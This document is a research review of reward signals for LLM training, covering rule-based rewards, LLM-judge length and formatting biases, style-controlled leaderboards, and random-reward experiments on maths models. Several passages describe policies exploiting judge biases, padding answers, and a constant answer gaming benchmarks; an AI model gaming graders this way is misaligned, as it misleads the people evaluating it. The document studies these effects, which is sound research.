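| Checklists | None | One criterion applied to every instruction |
| AI-written rubrics, made from references | None | Expert answers |
| Physicians' rubrics | About 34,000 criteria | – |

The first row assumes four ratings for each of OpenAI's 6,700 safety prompts. The last row is an estimate for 3,500 prompts, based on HealthBench's 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations.

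OpenAI's rules needed about 2% as many labelled answers as the human baseline. The saving in separate decisions is smaller, because researchers had to mark each proposition as true or false to refine the grader's prompts. If they marked only the propositions relevant to each type of request, they made around 7,600 decisions. When OpenAI cut the human baseline to 518 rated answers, a smaller policy's F1 fell from 85.7 to 81.5, while the rules achieved 94.1. This comparison is rough because the two sets of labels came from different people.

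The checklist method used no new human labels, but people still had to correct the reward. Early policies learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, so Viswanathan and colleagues added a criterion to every checklist that the answer should address the request directly and suit its context. Kim and Seo's repetition penalty was a similar correction, made after observing the policy's behavior. The 72B model that wrote and applied the checklists had also been post-trained.

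A small set of expert criteria can modestly improve a model. *Autorubric* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on instructions from a set of 402, each with about seven criteria curated by experts. The average score on 81 held-out instructions rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Answers became a third shorter, whereas the medical experiments produced overly long ones. The researchers picked the best checkpoint using the same 81 instructions, so the gain is probably a little overstated.

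AI-written criteria are cheaper but often miss what matters to people. *RubricBench* (2026) tested LLM judges with different rubrics. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 38.8% without a rubric and 57.8% with one it had written itself. Switching from self-written to human-written rubrics added about 26 points across the models tested, which suggests the judges were much better at applying good criteria than at writing them.

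AI-written criteria can also be too easy to satisfy. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a set of questions about pancreatic cancer, models scored 17.9 points higher on average under AI-written rubrics than under human-curated ones, and the best model reached 95.2%. The ranking of the 22 models hardly changed, so the easier rubrics would still work for comparing models. They would be less useful for training a strong policy, because GRPO learns from differences in reward and most of the policy's answers would score close to the maximum.

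## Do the judges that declare a match favour the same length and formatting?

Most of the policy matches depend on LLM judges. If a judge favours long, neatly formatted answers, a rule that produces such answers will look as good as a reward model, regardless of its effect on their substance.

Suppose the judge follows a Bradley-Terry model and prefers a policy's answer to the starting model's with probability σ(q + s), where q is the improvement in substance and s is a bonus for style. A policy with q = 0.3 and s = 0 wins 57% of comparisons, and so does one with q = 0 and s = 0.3. The policies in the 2023 length experiment won between 56% and 64%, so a modest style bonus could account for much of their gain.

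But training on a learned reward usually makes answers longer too, so the judge's bias may raise both policies' scores. That bias gives the heuristic an advantage only if the policy trained on it produces more of the features the judge favours.

### Which formats judges favour

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted seven features in the preferred and rejected answers of several datasets. The table compares about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena with about 170,000 GPT-4 verdicts from AlpacaEval. Every figure except length is the percentage of answers with the feature. An affirmative tone means an opening such as "Sure".

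| | Humans preferred | Humans rejected | GPT-4 preferred | GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Affirmative tone | 7.3% | 6.5% | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| Emojis | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Links | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

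Humans and GPT-4 both tend to prefer longer answers with more lists and bold text, and GPT-4's preferences look stronger. These counts can be misleading because better answers may also contain more lists, and because every AlpacaEval pair includes an answer from the same GPT-4 baseline. That baseline beats most models, so its formatting inflates the "GPT-4 preferred" column.

A second experiment removes both problems. For each feature, Zhang and colleagues took 200 answers that had it, made copies without it, and had several judges choose between the two versions. A judge with no preference about the feature would choose the version with it about half the time.

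| | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |

GPT-4 favoured every feature. The two conventional reward models, FsfairX and ArmoRM, were less consistent. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately, showed no preference on lists and tended to favour responses without links, but it almost always favoured responses with bold text.

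These percentages don't show how much weight a judge gives to formatting. When two answers are otherwise identical, bold text can decide the verdict every time even if it would hardly matter between answers of different quality. Zhang and colleagues give examples in which GPT-4 preferred worse content with better formatting, but they don't report how often this happens. This experiment had no human judges either, so it can't show how much GPT-4's preferences differ from human ones.

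Using human judges doesn't completely solve the problem. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

The instructions given to a judge may reduce its preference for lists. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and the answer with the higher average was preferred. The gap in list use between preferred and rejected answers was 6.6 points in UltraFeedback, compared with 11.8 in AlpacaEval.

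### How training amplifies a taste for formatting

A reward model can learn a format preference from very little data. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs from which they had removed answers with bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had the formatting and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They trained a separate reward model for each added dataset, and the table shows how often each model chose the formatted version.

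| Biased pairs added | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250 pairs) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Biased pairs can more easily have an effect in this setting, because the cleaned data contained no examples of a formatted answer losing, while real datasets have many. Even so, it is striking that 100 pairs out of 71,600 could move the preference for lists by 20 points.

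A policy can then exploit the preference, most simply through best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the preprint of the same study, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 256 answers per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. With a reward model biased towards bold text and lists, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained only on the cleaned data.

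Iterative DPO increased the use of formatting more than ordinary DPO did. Ordinary DPO trains on a single batch of the policy's answers, while the iterative version collects new ones from the updated policy after each round. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the policy used about as much bold text and as many lists as after ordinary DPO on 60,000. Further rounds increased formatting again, and PPO also produced more of it than ordinary DPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding formatting is much easier than improving content, so training that repeatedly scores the policy's new answers soon leads it to add formatting.

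Most of the policies in the matches were trained with PPO or GRPO. If the learned reward models favoured the same formatting as the judge, policies trained on them had a good chance of benefiting from it too.

### Correcting a judge for length

AlpacaEval has a model answer 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a fixed baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

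P(judge prefers model m to baseline b) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ / sd(Δ)) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The θ terms represent the general strength of the model and the baseline. Δ is the difference in length between their answers, sd(Δ) is its standard deviation, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. Because tanh flattens out, extra length has less and less effect. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x, since a model may be relatively better at some tasks than others.

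The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all the instructions with Δ set to zero. Suppose a model's strength term is −0.4, φ is 0.8 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring difficulty, the predicted probability of winning is σ(−0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76), or about 55%. With Δ at zero, it is σ(−0.4), or about 40%, so the model's apparent lead came entirely from length.

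The correction makes the benchmark much harder to game by changing verbosity. The baseline model had a raw win rate of 22.9% against its own standard answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. With length control, the range narrowed to 41.9–51.6%.

Rankings changed considerably. An older version of GPT-4 rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. An open model based on Mistral, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell eight places as its win rate went from 34.9% to 30.0%. The biggest drops were among open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that developers had trained them, deliberately or not, to exploit the judge's bias towards long answers.

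Length control does not adjust for formatting, and it offers little protection against deliberate cheating. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that a constant answer unrelated to the prompt could get top-ranked scores on Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, where its length-controlled win rate was 86.5%. None of the rules used as rewards was designed to deceive a judge in this way, so the result is a reason for caution about the benchmarks but does not explain why those rules matched learned reward models.

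*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence against treating a win rate as a measure of ability. The researchers built a large collection of tests with more concrete measures of alignment, and report that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with those measures.

### Correcting human votes for style

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to its visitors' votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's operators added style to that model:

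P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ · Z )

The β terms are the models' strengths. Z contains four style differences, in token count and in the numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and lists, and γ holds a coefficient for each. Each difference is calculated as (A − B) / (A + B) and then normalised. Dividing by the sum makes a 20-token gap count for more between short responses (0.33 for 40 tokens against 20) than between long ones (0.02 for 520 against 500).

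Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in the normalised length measure raises the chance of winning a vote from 50% to about 56%. The same advantage in bold text raises it to only 50.5%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent effect of lists therefore came from longer answers containing more of them.

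These are modest effects on a single vote, but they shift rankings because many models have similar strengths.

| Model | Overall rank | With style control | Rank on hard prompts | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, lost the most. Grok-2-mini ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall before the correction and 14 places lower after it.

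Style control is still in use in 2026. Arena's *FAQ* lists it as an extension of the Bradley-Terry model behind its rankings, and Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and emotional tone. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard stopped applying style control by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, Arena added corrections for two other biases in a new kind of vote, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the developer whose models had answered earlier in the conversation.

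Practice varies more in research papers. In their 2026 experiments, Yin and colleagues reported length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates and an Arena-Hard score adjusted for length and formatting, but raw AlpacaEval win rates still appear.

### Do the matches survive?

The table lists the evidence for each match that doesn't depend on an uncorrected LLM judge.

| Rule | Main evaluation | Other evidence | Does the match hold up? |
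|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | Simulated annotators | Answer lengths, similar on two of three datasets | Uncertain |
| Distinct trigrams | GPT-4 | Word overlap with references, fact checks | Not on word overlap |
| Kim and Seo's full rule | GPT-4 | The same two tests | Yes |
| BLEU | GPT-4.1-mini | Two human raters, fact checks | Probably |
| ROUGE-L | GPT-4 | Four human raters | The rule did better |
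| Checklists | LLM judges | Length-controlled AlpacaEval, IFEval | Only on explicit constraints |
| OpenAI's safety rules | Researchers, without knowing the model | – | Yes |
| Format and length in mathematics | Answer key | – | Yes |

The 2023 length-only result used a judge that was not corrected for length, but a bias towards longer answers can't easily explain why the length-trained policy did about as well as the one trained on a learned reward. On Stack and RLCD, the two policies' average answers differed by only four or five tokens. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the learned reward wrote answers almost twice as long, so a length bias would have favoured that policy.

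The bias could still explain part of why both policies beat the SFT model, although picking the longest of eight SFT answers gained little or nothing on two of the three datasets. If the shared gain comes mostly from the judge favouring longer answers, the match is real but uninteresting, because it shows only that a token count and a reward model are equally effective at raising a biased judge's scores.

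The objection is most damaging to the trigram formula, the version of Kim and Seo's rule that uses only length and a repetition penalty. The policy trained with it beat the one trained with UltraRM when GPT-4 was the judge, but scored less than half as much on SuperNI, which measures word overlap. Some of that gap arises because SuperNI penalises wordy answers, and the UltraRM policy had only a small lead on the fact checks.

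The evidence for Kim and Seo's full rule is much stronger. On the same prompts, the policy trained with it beat the one trained with UltraRM on win rate, SuperNI and fact checks. A bias towards length is unlikely to explain all three results, because SuperNI favours shorter answers.

Correcting for any formatting bias in the judge would probably improve BLEU's results relative to the reward model's. The policy trained on the reward model used markdown more often than the BLEU policy, so a judge that favours formatting would have favoured the reward model's policy. The small blind human comparison also found no large loss of quality from BLEU.

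An uncorrected judge can even hide a rule's advantage. In the ROUGE-L experiment of Li, Chang and colleagues, GPT-4 gave first place to the wordy policy trained on a learned reward, while the human raters ranked it last. Anyone relying on GPT-4 would have concluded that word overlap was a poor substitute for the reward model.

In the checklist experiment, the choice of benchmark mattered a lot. The checklist achieved 87% of the Skywork reward model's gain on Arena-Hard, but only 17% on length-controlled AlpacaEval. The two benchmarks also use different prompts, so length control may not be the reason for the difference. The checklist's advantage on explicit constraints is more trustworthy, because programs can check the answers on IFEval.

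The objection applies least to the safety and mathematics results. OpenAI's researchers judged whether an answer was unsafe or refused a harmless request, which leaves little room for formatting to affect the judgement. In mathematics, a longer or neater solution gets no credit if the final answer is wrong.

### Is structure a bias or part of quality?

Formatting can make an answer better. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and bold headings help readers find the relevant part of a long answer. If users prefer structure for these reasons, a correction that removes every effect of style also removes credit for some real quality.

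LMSYS acknowledges that its regression may attribute some of the benefit of being right to length. A model that works through a reasoning question step by step will write a longer answer and be right more often, and a regression can't separate the two effects on the vote. Arena gives the same warning about its correction for tone, since positive answers may also be better. Dubois and colleagues simply assume that the goal is to compare answers as if they were equally long.

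Some evidence suggests that length control removes more bias than information about quality. It raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, at a time when Arena did not yet correct its own votes for style. If GPT-4 had favoured length only as much as Arena's voters did, controlling for length should have moved AlpacaEval's rankings further from Arena's. The improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07), and it doesn't show that the voters' own preference for length was a mistake.

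Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove the format preference from a reward model. They trained it to produce two scores that together predicted the human or AI choice, and penalised any correlation between the first score and the amount of bold text or lists. The share of comparisons in which it preferred the formatted version fell from 89.0% to 50.5% for bold and from 92.5% to 53.0% for lists. On RewardBench, accuracy fell by about a point on ordinary chat, stayed level on safety, and rose slightly on hard chat and by nearly five points on reasoning. But the test excluded pairs in which only one answer had bold text or a list, where formatting might have been a useful sign of quality.

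A format preference that is reasonable in a person can also be harmful in a reward. A reader who likes a list for comparing six items doesn't want one in every answer, but a policy that gets a little extra reward for each list will keep adding them. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that even a format preference intrinsic to people can cause trouble once a policy optimises for it.

LMSYS proposed randomised trials of formatting with human readers. Until someone runs them, the practical approach is to report both the raw score, which counts all of style's effect as quality, and the corrected score, which counts none of it. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, adjusting for style removed less than 5% of the learned reward's gain on Arena-Hard, so the choice of score hardly affects the conclusion. The choice could matter a great deal for the trigram formula's lead over UltraRM, but only the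 raw score is available for that comparison.

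## How can a rule that predicts preferences poorly still train a good model?

Kim and Seo's rule was bad at picking the better of two given answers, yet training a model on it almost continuously raised that model's score from a strong reward model. Judges that favour long or neatly formatted answers may explain some results like this. Another possible explanation is that a reward only has to rank the policy's own answers, which may differ from one another in far fewer ways than the answers in a preference dataset. The starting model may also already have the ability that training seems to add, so a crude reward is enough to bring it out.

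### What the policy learns first

As with the length rewards earlier, the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β is a reweighted version of the starting model π₀:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It helps to write t for 1/β, which rises from zero as the penalty weakens.

Take any measurable feature f of an answer, such as its length. For a given prompt, its average under the ideal policy is

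E_t[f] = E₀[ f · exp(t·r) ] / E₀[ exp(t·r) ]

where E₀ is an average over the starting model's answers. Differentiating with respect to t gives

dE_t[f] / dt = E_t[ f·r ] − E_t[f] · E_t[r] = Cov_t(f, r)

When t is zero, the policy is still the starting model, so the average of f begins to change at the rate Cov₀(f, r), the covariance between the feature and the reward over the starting model's answers. If the penalty is strong, the total change is roughly Cov₀(f, r) / β.

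Suppose half of the starting model's answers contain an example, and the reward r is 1 for those answers and 0 for the rest. The covariance between the reward and containing an example is then 0.25. With β at 10, the approximation predicts that the share of answers with an example will rise by about 2.5 percentage points, to 52.5%, and the exact formula gives the same figure. With β at 1, the approximation gives 75% and the exact formula 73%. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a version that is exact for any β, which replaces r in the covariance with exp(r/β) divided by its average.

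Two rewards that have the same covariance with every feature will initially change the policy in the same way. If one reward's covariances are all twice as large, it changes the policy in the same direction twice as fast, and a larger β cancels that difference. The formula doesn't include accuracy on human-labelled pairs.

### How length can stand in for a reward that values truthfulness

Imagine a learned reward model that scores answers by

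r = 0.6 × length + 1.0 × truthfulness

Among the starting model's answers to a prompt, length has a standard deviation of 1 and truthfulness a standard deviation of 0.2, and the two are uncorrelated. The variance of r is 0.6² × 1² + 1.0² × 0.2², or 0.40, and length contributes 0.36 of it. The correlation between length and r is 0.6 / √0.40, or about 0.95. At the same β, a policy trained only on the length term would initially achieve 0.36 / 0.40, or 90%, of the gain in r that a policy trained on r would.

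The reward model gives truthfulness more weight per unit than length. Its scores still differ mostly because of length, since the starting model's answers vary a lot in length and hardly at all in truthfulness. A match on such samples can't show that the reward model gives truthfulness little weight.

A length reward can improve truthfulness without measuring it. If length and truthfulness have a correlation of 0.5 in the samples, the length term alone raises truthfulness by 0.06/β, compared with 0.10/β for the full reward.

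The two rewards diverge once the answers vary in other ways. The table shows r, calculated with the same formula, for three sets of answers in which length and truthfulness are again uncorrelated.

| Answers from | Standard deviation of length | Standard deviation of truthfulness | Correlation of length with r | Share of the gain from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 90% |
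| The starting model, on harder prompts | 1 | 1 | 0.51 | 26% |
| A policy after long training | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 8% |

On hard prompts, the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so truthfulness varies much more. It also varies more when answers come from several models, as they do in many preference datasets. This is one reason a rule can predict the labels in those datasets poorly but still work well as a training signal for a single model.

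Long training also separates the length reward from the learned reward. The covariance at each stage depends on the answers that the current policy writes. Once nearly all of them are close to the length limit, they can't get much longer, and the learned reward mostly favours the more truthful ones. The length reward then provides no more useful training signal, and the policy may start to pad its answers, as in Kim and Seo's longer runs. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, saw padding even with a reward that combined length with correctness. With enough training, their model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them.

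Monteiro Paes and colleagues bound how much true reward is lost by training on a substitute. The loss is at most a constant times the typical difference between the two rewards on the starting model's answers. But the constant depends on β, and the effect of any difference grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. A close match under a strong penalty is therefore little evidence of a close match under a weak one.

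The formulas describe an ideal policy, which real training doesn't reach. In experiments on summarisation and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO gained far less reward than the ideal policy would at the same distance from the starting model. Best-of-n sampling came close to the ideal. The covariances therefore predict the direction of the change from training better than its size.

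### Why an inaccurate reward can teach faster

If f is the reward r itself, its covariance with r is the variance of r. A reward that gives almost the same score to everything the policy writes will therefore rise slowly, no matter how well it ranks those answers.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves a related result for policy gradient training, which includes PPO and GRPO. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound also applies to the true reward that the reward model is meant to represent.

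The paper shows that, for a simplified kind of policy, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model but fast with an almost wholly inaccurate one, if the inaccurate one gives a high score to one good answer that the policy already produces fairly often. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because a reward model that gives clearly different scores to one policy's answers may give nearly equal scores to another's.

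To test this, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several rewards. ArmoRM served as the true reward and was used to label the training pairs. The table shows some of the rewards, rescaled to a common scale.

| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
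| Reward model trained on a mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with the margins squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward ranked every pair correctly, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few rewards, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the exact values mean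 little.

High variance in the training reward helps only if that reward is positively correlated with the true reward. In a second experiment with public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every policy. Its own score rose the most, but without a matching rise in the true reward. Improvement in the true reward depends on its covariance with the training reward, which equals their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. A high standard deviation can therefore make up for a mediocre correlation, at least early in training. In longer runs with learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

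This may help explain the short length-only runs of 2023. A token count gives a policy's answers widely different scores, so the policy could improve faster at first than it would with a better reward that scores them all about the same. However, none of the experiments on variance used a hand-written rule, and GRPO should weaken the effect because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

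### Noise and coin flips

Covariance also explains why training can work even when many rewards are randomly wrong. Suppose a correct answer should earn 1 and a wrong one 0, but the reward is flipped at random with probability p. This multiplies the reward's covariance with every feature by 1 − 2p. With 30% of rewards flipped, training should go in the same direction at 40% of the original strength, although the noise also makes each update less reliable. Errors that favour some feature, such as length, don't cancel out like this.

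At 50% the covariance is zero, so the ideal policy is the starting model. But Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that coin-flip rewards could produce large gains. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba mathematics model, with five different rewards. The table shows the gains on MATH-500, which has 500 competition-style problems and on which the starting model scored 49.4%.

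| What earned a reward | Gain in points | Share of the gain from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 100% |
| The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 | 93% |
| A common answer that was wrong | 24.1 | 83% |
| A coin flip | 21.4 | 74% |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 | 47% |

A coin flip carries no information about mathematics, so the starting model must have supplied much of the gain.

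Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to the model's habit of writing Python code while solving a problem, even though it couldn't run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without code. Training on any of the rewards made code more common at first, and with random rewards the share of answers containing it eventually reached 96%. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, about half the gain from training on correct answers.

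The same sentence cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model had no such skill. Random and wrong rewards almost never improved the Llama and OLMo models in the study, and sometimes made them worse.

*The climb carves wisdom deeper than the summit* (Lv et al.) studied noisy rewards rather than purely random ones. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list its method among several that improved Qwen2.5 but did not carry over to Llama or OLMo.

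### Why a coin flip changes the model at all

One possible explanation is GRPO's clipping, which limits how far an update can usefully move a word's probability. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.5 has bounds of 0.4 and 0.6. Under random rewards, a word that crosses either bound is pushed back, on average, towards its starting probability. A word with a probability of 0.85 has an upper bound of 1.02, which is impossible to reach, so it can only cross the lower bound and be pushed up. Words that were already likely therefore become likelier, and a common habit such as writing code would spread in the same way.

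Shao and colleagues turned off clipping in three ways, and random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, though scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance. In their 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, they attribute the gain to clipping, whereas they had left the mechanism open in the first version.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculate that the clipping bias is too small to be a useful learning signal and mainly makes the policy's output more predictable, which doesn't by itself improve the policy. They also report gains from random rewards for Llama and QwQ models. The results in *Mirage or Method?* (2025) fall in between, since such rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of task.

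The prompt also affects the results. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Since there was no problem to solve, the instruction must have drawn out behaviour the model already had. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, calls the cause of the gains an open question, partly because the studies differ in prompts, models and clipping.

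### Did the model already know the answers?

Wu and colleagues argue instead that Qwen2.5 had memorised the benchmark. They showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

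They then trained on newly generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Only correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverting the correct rewards quickly ruined the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards makes a model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

The memorisation is hard to dispute, but the arithmetic test doesn't prove that it explains the whole gain. Problems with long strings of fractions and cubes differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. A habit that helps with word problems might be useless for computing an answer to ten decimal places without a calculator. AIME 2025 is a better check because the competition was held after the model's training data ended. Shao and colleagues found that rewards other than the correct answer changed the AIME 2025 score by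 between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The competition has only 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one question.

Some of the gain may also come from a badly chosen baseline. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the fixed text placed around each question, substantially lowered the Qwen base models' scores. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it had without the template.

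### Format and length without an answer key

Memorisation is a weaker explanation for the results of Xin and colleagues, who trained mathematics models on formatting and length. An answer earns 1 for valid formatting, plus a length reward based on x, its length as a fraction of the maximum:

length reward = 1 − (1 − x/p)² if x ≤ p

length reward = 1 − 2 · ( (x − p) / (1 − p) )² if x > p

The turning point p is normally 0.5. A correctly formatted answer scores 1.75 if it uses a quarter of the available length, 2 if it uses half, 1.5 if it uses three quarters and 0 if it uses all of it. An answer with invalid formatting never scores above 0.

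The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Correct answers | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with extra mathematics training | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
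| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

Unlike rewards assigned by coin flip, these rewards worked in every model family, though all six models had specialised in mathematics. Rewarding format alone achieved only 59% of the gain from rewarding correct answers on the Llama model and 44% on Mathstral, so length contributed substantially on those two models.

Xin and colleagues also tested the 7B Qwen model on three benchmarks for which Wu and colleagues had found little sign of memorisation. Its average rose from 5.2 to 16.3 with correct answers, 14.6 with format alone and 18.8 with format and length. The model still reached 55.0 on the original three benchmarks with clipping switched off, so clipping doesn't explain the gains either. The chat template may explain part of them, since Xin and colleagues used one throughout.

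The strongest evidence that the model already had the ability comes from giving it more attempts. Before training, the 7B model solved 50.8% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt, but it solved 94.0% at least once in 64 attempts. Training on correct answers raised the one-attempt score to 74.6%, but the 64-attempt score only to 94.4%. On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, however, it raised the 64-attempt score from 63.3% to 73.3%, a gain of three questions, compared with 66.7% for training on format and length. Three questions are too few to show that the model learned something new from the answer key, though it may have.

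### How the two explanations fit together

The reweighting formula already contains a mild form of the base-model explanation. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. The reward can only make answers the model could already write more or less likely. For a model that solves most problems in some of its attempts, a reward for finishing neatly and not rambling may be enough guidance.

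An arbitrary reward probably won't train a good chat model. In the BLEU experiments, random rewards barely helped a 7B model, while BLEU helped the same model a lot. The reward seems to need to correlate with something judges like, but length, relevance or overlap with a good answer can be enough.

### What a matching experiment needs

An experiment that compares a simple rule with a learned reward model can rule out most of these alternatives with a few controls:

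- **Scores on the starting model's own answers.** Researchers can compute how each reward covaries with length, truthfulness and other features before any training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues typically needed fewer than a thousand answers per prompt to estimate the achievable gain.
- **Prompts that separate the rewards.** These should include questions that the starting model gets right only some of the time.
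- **A random reward.** The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines, along with tests on several model families. Several runs per reward are also necessary, because random rewards can help or hurt by luck.
- **A well-prompted starting model.** Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompting with a few worked examples, which requires no training.
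- **Benchmarks newer than the model.** Otherwise training may only be improving its recall.
- **Long runs with several checkpoints.** Comparing policies at the same KL distance from the starting model also prevents one reward from looking better just because it moved the policy further.

Even with all these controls, a match between policies is indirect evidence about whether a reward model ignores truthfulness. A researcher can test this without training a policy by changing a fact in an answer, keeping its length and style the same, and checking whether the reward model's score changes.

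## Is the shallow signal in the human labels or in what the reward model learns from them?

A reward model can end up favouring long, compliant and neatly formatted answers in two ways. Annotators may have chosen answers for those features, in which case even a reward model that learned their preferences perfectly would favour them too. Or annotators may have chosen for many reasons, and the reward model learned only the ones that are easy to detect. The first problem calls for better labels, while the second calls for better ways of learning from existing ones. Most of the evidence points to the second, though annotators also favour some of these features, and noisy labels make subtler preferences harder to learn.

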